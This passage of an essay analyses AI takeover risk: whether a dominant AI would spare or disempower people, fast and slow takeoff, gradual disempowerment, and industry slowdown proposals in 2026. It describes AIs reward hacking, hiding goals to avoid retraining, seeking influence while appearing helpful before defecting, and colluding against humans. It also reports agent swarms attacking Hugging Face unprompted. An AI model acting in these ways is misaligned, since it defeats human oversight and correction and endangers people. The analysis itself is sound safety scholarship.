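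In a related exchange, Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about weak creatures' own preferences, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AI systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the systems for treating people well. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would end up a million times less kind than humans. Soares answered that an AI could help the weak in many ways that most people would hate. For example, it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers would survive.

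Christiano makes a stronger argument than Soares about whether an AI would use the resources needed to keep people alive. Soares's argument requires the AI's concern for living people to be almost exactly zero, or aimed at the wrong thing, and it is hard to be confident of that when nobody understands how AIs form preferences. But Christiano's numbers cover only the resources needed for survival.

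#### Survival without freedom

A dominant AI could risk more by leaving people free than by letting them live. A free population might try to build a rival superintelligence, so an AI that spared people would have a reason to supervise them closely. One commenter on Soares's post thought it could easily provide several superintelligent police for every human. People under this supervision might be safe and comfortable, but they couldn't do anything the AI saw as a threat.

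Political rights would require the AI to give up far more still, because they would give people a say in how it used its own resources. If people could veto its plans for 1 percent of those resources, they would control ten billion times as much as the trillionth it might use to keep them alive. An AI that cared just enough to give up that trillionth would have no reason to agree to this.

### What training produces

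Yudkowsky and Soares give an especially pessimistic account of AI values in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, but nobody chooses the drives it develops or can reliably check what they are. The book compares this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet things because sugar contains energy. When people learned enough chemistry, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own drives in similarly unexpected ways that don't involve people.

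The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is much more optimistic. He compares AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might eventually surpass everyone else in intelligence but would probably work within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government. He saw GPT-4's apparently ethical behavior as a reason for hope, though he accepted it could conceivably be fake.

Both comparisons have problems. No one guided evolution by reading creatures' thoughts or correcting their mistakes, while developers can test an AI and retrain it. Genetically engineered humans would still have human brains and upbringings, while an AI has neither. Training on human writing also exposes an AI to the whole range of human characters, including tyrants.

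Existing systems show that training can produce goals nobody intended. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for some measurable result, such as its score in a video game. Dung points out that AIs trained this way frequently find a trick that collects rewards without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. They become very good at getting a reward that doesn't quite match what their developers wanted.

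Language models are a less clear case because they learn to imitate human writing before they go through reinforcement learning. Imitation might give them some human kindness, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen or erode. Dung adds that an AI's final goal is harder to identify if developers trained it by a method other than reinforcement learning.

So the evidence is far too weak to support either the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain or confidence that current methods will produce good values. Premise 5 requires only that a benign disposition is not assured, and the game-playing AIs show that training can fail to produce the intended behavior.

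### Four ways it could turn out

The outcomes fall into a rough order, from the least concern for others to the most respect for them.

| Outcome | What the dominant AI wants | What others have |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | nothing that requires people, or something they are in the way of | nothing |
| Survival at its pleasure | to keep some people alive, or to use them | their lives, as long as it suits the AI |
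| Benevolent guardianship | people's welfare, as it understands it | safety and comfort, but no say |
| Rights it binds itself to respect | to leave people free even when it disagrees with them | rights that don't depend on its opinion of their choices |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups extinction and permanent disempowerment under the "extinction doctrine". Both would follow from losing control of a superintelligence, but they could be very different for the people affected. Extinction isn't necessarily the worse of the two, since many people would rather die than spend decades in one of Armstrong's coffins.

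A guardian AI could give people far better lives. But it would overrule them whenever it thought it knew better, and they could not appeal. It might also be good only to humans. If it learned its values from people, it might treat animals much as people do, and it might not care about digital minds.

An AI could bind itself in two ways. It could make respect for rights a final goal. Everyone else would still depend on its disposition, but that disposition might be very stable, because AIs usually have reason to protect their goals from change. Or it could give courts or other AIs enough power to stop it. People's rights would then be enforceable again, and the AI would no longer be dominant in the sense of premise 3.

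Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt the goal of honoring its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. But this reason applies only while the agent needs partners. An AI that controlled everything would commit itself only if it already wanted to, so anyone hoping for the fourth outcome should try to secure it before an AI gains that control.

The same outcomes are possible if the AI obeys a few people, but then they depend on what those people want.

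### Less time to find and correct a bad disposition

Testing a new AI takes time, and a fast takeoff makes the results out of date sooner. If ability doubles every month, a system that takes two months to audit will be only a quarter as capable as the newest one by the time the audit ends.

A fast takeoff also leaves time for fewer rounds of testing. Suppose each round has a 20 percent chance of exposing a bad disposition. Ten rounds would expose it 89 percent of the time, but two rounds would expose it only 36 percent of the time. This assumes the rounds are independent, and if every test missed the same flaw, ten rounds would be no better than two.

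Developers have to find a bad disposition and also retrain the AI while it is still unable to stop them. As an AI becomes more capable, it is more likely to realize that retraining would change its goals, and better able to hide those goals. In a soft takeoff, developers might have years between the first signs of a bad disposition and when the AI could resist correction. In a hard takeoff, they might have weeks, and by then the AI might already be training its successor.

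AI could speed up safety research too. Millions of automated researchers might need only a day for an audit that would take people months. But people would first have to trust those researchers, which might well share the flaw they were supposed to find.

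## Whether a soft takeoff would protect others

A soft takeoff could still leave others without enforceable rights, because they lose those rights whenever they can no longer resist, and that could happen even over twenty years. It does look much safer than a hard takeoff, since most of the dangers described so far get worse when people run short of time.

### What people could do with more time

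People who prefer a soft takeoff hope it would bring warning signs, allow repeated correction, let rivals check each other and leave time to make laws.

Warning signs help only if someone checks for them often enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which events would make them change their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. If AI's ability doubles every two years, a government that checks once a year will notice such an event at most half a doubling late. If ability doubles every month, the government could notice twelve doublings late, when AI is already about 4,000 times as capable as it was at the time of the event.

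Problems are easiest to correct when early failures are small. Flying became very safe largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. In a soft takeoff, an AI that misbehaved might likewise do limited damage, and its developers could fix the cause before building a stronger one. But a fix that only taught the AI to hide its misbehavior would make the next failure harder to see.

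Rivals can check each other if they stay close, but this doesn't necessarily protect anyone else.

Lawmaking is slow even by the standards of a soft takeoff. The EU's AI Act came into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, a law that took 40 months would come into force after 33 years' worth of progress.

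A soft takeoff is also worse in one respect, because a benign AI might have to compete for years with dangerous AIs that already existed and accepted fewer restrictions. A benign AI that took off quickly would only have to be capable enough to stop people from building a dangerous one.

### Losing control gradually

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but doesn't consider it safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he rejects the usual picture of an AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, and describes two other ways to fail.

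In Christiano's first scenario, AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. A police force might ask it to reduce crime and measure success by the number of reported crimes. The AI could then do well by discouraging people from reporting them. If companies and governments made the same mistake everywhere, the figures would keep improving while people understood less and less of what was happening. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

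In the second, training favors AIs that seek influence, because such AIs have a good reason to look helpful. They behave well for years and take over more and more work. Then a war or another shock disrupts society, some of them stop cooperating, and the others no longer gain by cooperating either. This is his "bang", a sudden loss of control at the end of a slow takeoff.

Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't take their work back once they had handed it to something like 100 billion AI workers, about twelve for every person alive. By then the AIs would be doing almost everything, and they wouldn't want people to take it back.

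#### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI seeking it. The paper argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, whose support a coup also requires. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

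If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these reasons to serve people weaken. A company that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against any law that would slow the change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. If the economy grows 20-fold while the share that people control falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, their income doubles. But if land prices rise as fast as the economy, they can afford only a tenth as much land as before.

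Nobody has to break a law or start a war for this to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process not caused by any single agent or event. Such a process is hard to resist through the courts because there may be nobody to sue.

#### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out opposition. In them, every change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster without a serious fight. People still decide whether to use what technology makes possible, and he thinks they would organise against such a slide. He also thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrived, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

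People have begun to react. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for ways to slow AI down if necessary. This supports Jedlička, but it also fits the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI companies have to listen to these employees because they still need their work. If AI took over their research, the same letter would have much less influence.

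So opposition probably has to come early. Oil states are a useful comparison because their governments can also get rich without taxing most people's work. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. This suggests that good institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens' work, although Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government, army and most of its economy.

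Another reply is that people could live off their investments. If the AIs reliably obeyed their owners, human shareholders would still decide what the economy was for. But the poorest half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth, so most people would depend on the wealthy or on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that the incentives would change. Their case about the outcome is less convincing, because people would have years to notice the change and would start with all the votes and nearly all the property.

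### Four cases

A takeoff can be fast or slow, and either kind can produce one winner or several. The table shows who could enforce rights in each case, assuming that the most capable AIs act for themselves.

| | One winner | Many winners |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Nobody can enforce rights against the winner. | The AIs can enforce rights against each other. People probably can't enforce any against them. |
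| **Slow** | Everyone can enforce rights against the leader until its lead becomes control. | People can enforce rights at first, and later only with the help of some of the AIs. |

The old argument describes a fast takeoff with one winner. In that case, people might still be able to enforce rights against each other, as people under a dictator can usually sue a neighbor, but only while the winner allowed it.

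A fast takeoff could have many winners. Suppose every large developer's AI became superhuman within the same month. No AI could safely attack the others, so each would have rights that the others had to respect. People would have almost no time to secure a place in whatever rules the AIs agreed on. If each AI obeyed a different government instead, citizens would have some protection against foreign powers, but little against their own government.

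After he corrected his argument, Kokotajlo still thought a slow takeoff could have one winner. Courts, rivals and foreign governments could resist the leader for years, but they might never find a moment when fighting seemed worthwhile. Suppose they would lose 20 units by fighting, and the leader takes 5 units from them at a time. No single step is worth a fight, but after ten steps they have lost 50 units. They would do better to agree on a limit early and fight over the first step past it.

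A slow takeoff with many winners is the gradual disempowerment scenario. A woman whose insurer's AI cheats her can still take the company to court. But if AIs also work as the judges and the police, she can win only if some AIs enforce her rights against other AIs. Her rights protect her as long as those AIs want to enforce them or have something to lose by not doing so.

#### AIs that respect only each other's rights

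With many winners, the AIs could respect each other's property and still take people's land, as white Americans did to the Cherokee.

European governments did something similar in Africa. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory there. No African ruler took part. The rules helped the European powers avoid fighting each other, and by 1914 those powers controlled about 90 percent of the continent.

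Ethiopia was one of the exceptions. Its emperor bought modern rifles from competing European countries, and his army defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Competition between strong powers can therefore help weaker ones, provided a strong power gains by helping. People could offer an AI quite a lot early in a soft takeoff, including legal recognition and access to chip factories, but later they might have nothing it needed.

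AIs might also find it easier to trust each other than to trust people. If they could inspect each other's code, they might be able to check whether a promise was sincere, which they couldn't do with a human.

According to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He therefore wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from AI training documents. His proposal is nearly the opposite of Salib and Goldstein's, which would give AIs legal rights. Removing that speculation wouldn't prevent AIs from respecting each other's property for purely selfish reasons.

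Having many AIs gives people more chances that one will care about them. Suppose each of five AIs has a 30 percent chance of caring enough to use some of its resources to protect people. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one cares is 83 percent, compared with 30 percent with only one AI. Keeping people alive might take so few resources that one AI could offer the others something in exchange for leaving people alone. However, developers train their AIs in similar ways, so the chances are probably far from independent. Having more AIs also raises the chance that one is hostile and threatens people to get something from the AI that cares.

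### Whether the case for doom needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that training would give a superintelligence drives that nobody intended. Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's conclusion also requires a fast takeoff.

The book claims that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because a failed attempt would leave nobody to try again. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk, argued that this made sense if AI suddenly became vastly more capable, but that if it improved gradually, people could learn from weaker systems first. MacAskill made a similar criticism, and thought that those weaker systems could also help with safety research.

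Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that the argument doesn't depend on speed. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could kill everyone if it tried. For that system, developers will have to trust methods they could test only on systems incapable of killing everyone.

Harms is right that a soft takeoff still has such a moment, but the risk also depends on how different the first dangerous system is from the last safe one. An engineer who has tested a bridge with 95 tons has better reason to trust it with 100 tons than one who has tested it with a single ton. Unlike a bridge, an AI might behave differently when it knows it can get away with it, in which case many successful tests could mean very little. So a soft takeoff weakens the book's claim that disaster is almost certain, but it doesn't remove the danger.

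### Choosing a slower takeoff

Developers and governments partly decide how fast a takeoff is. According to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks after its AI agents behaved in unintended ways, and reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

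Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

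#### Supporters and opponents

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with the general direction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed "deliberate pacing", but said that a handful of companies must not control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company already had enough reason to make its own AI safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, thought market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, President Trump rejected a significant slowdown because the United States might lose its lead over China.

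Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. The investor Michael Burry pointed out that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in front. According to Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree not to build superintelligence. A self-interested motive is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the limits, though it doesn't make the warning false.

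Despite his support, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would not slow self-improvement inside a company, and outsiders would see less of it.

On 28 September, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a separate warning. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that automated research could compress years of progress into months and turn a modest lead into a decisive one. It recommends a speed limit on AI capabilities and ways to shut down dangerous research. The group considered an intelligence explosion far from certain, since limited computing power or diminishing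 returns could prevent it (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Some academics were more sceptical. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" about self-improvement, according to Scientific American.

#### How much fourteen days would buy

Amodei made his proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted the law to limit the speed of self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on better AI. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

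In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

The arithmetic supports him on the voluntary wait. Häggström assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become critically dangerous. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, so a hard takeoff could still happen. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

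#### Whether slowing the leader helps its rivals

A company that slows down alone may let someone else take the lead. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place" (quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that analyst Gene Munster expected little restraint and compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 mph instead of 200. It also reports that the head of a cybersecurity company warned that coordination could give open-source AI an advantage.

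Amodei wants to slow rivals too, by limiting sales of advanced chips to China and better protecting models against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A leader can safely give up more time if its rivals make some of their progress by copying it. Suppose a company is four months ahead and halves its pace. If its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after eight months, and the company has gained four months for safety work. But if half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, the rival slows to three quarters of its old pace. The rival takes 16 months to catch up, and the company gains eight months for safety work.

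The time gained by slowing down also has to be worth the risk of losing the lead. Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster at full speed and a 5 percent chance if it slows down, while a careless rival has a 30 percent chance. If the careful company would certainly finish first at full speed, slowing down reduces the total risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who trusts the careful company more or the rival less will get a lower limit.

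If both sides slowed down together, the careful company could take its time without losing its lead. Each side would need to know that the other was keeping its promise, but inspectors can't use satellites to monitor software development as they once used them to count missile silos. GovAI therefore recommends developing ways to verify such an agreement before anyone needs one.
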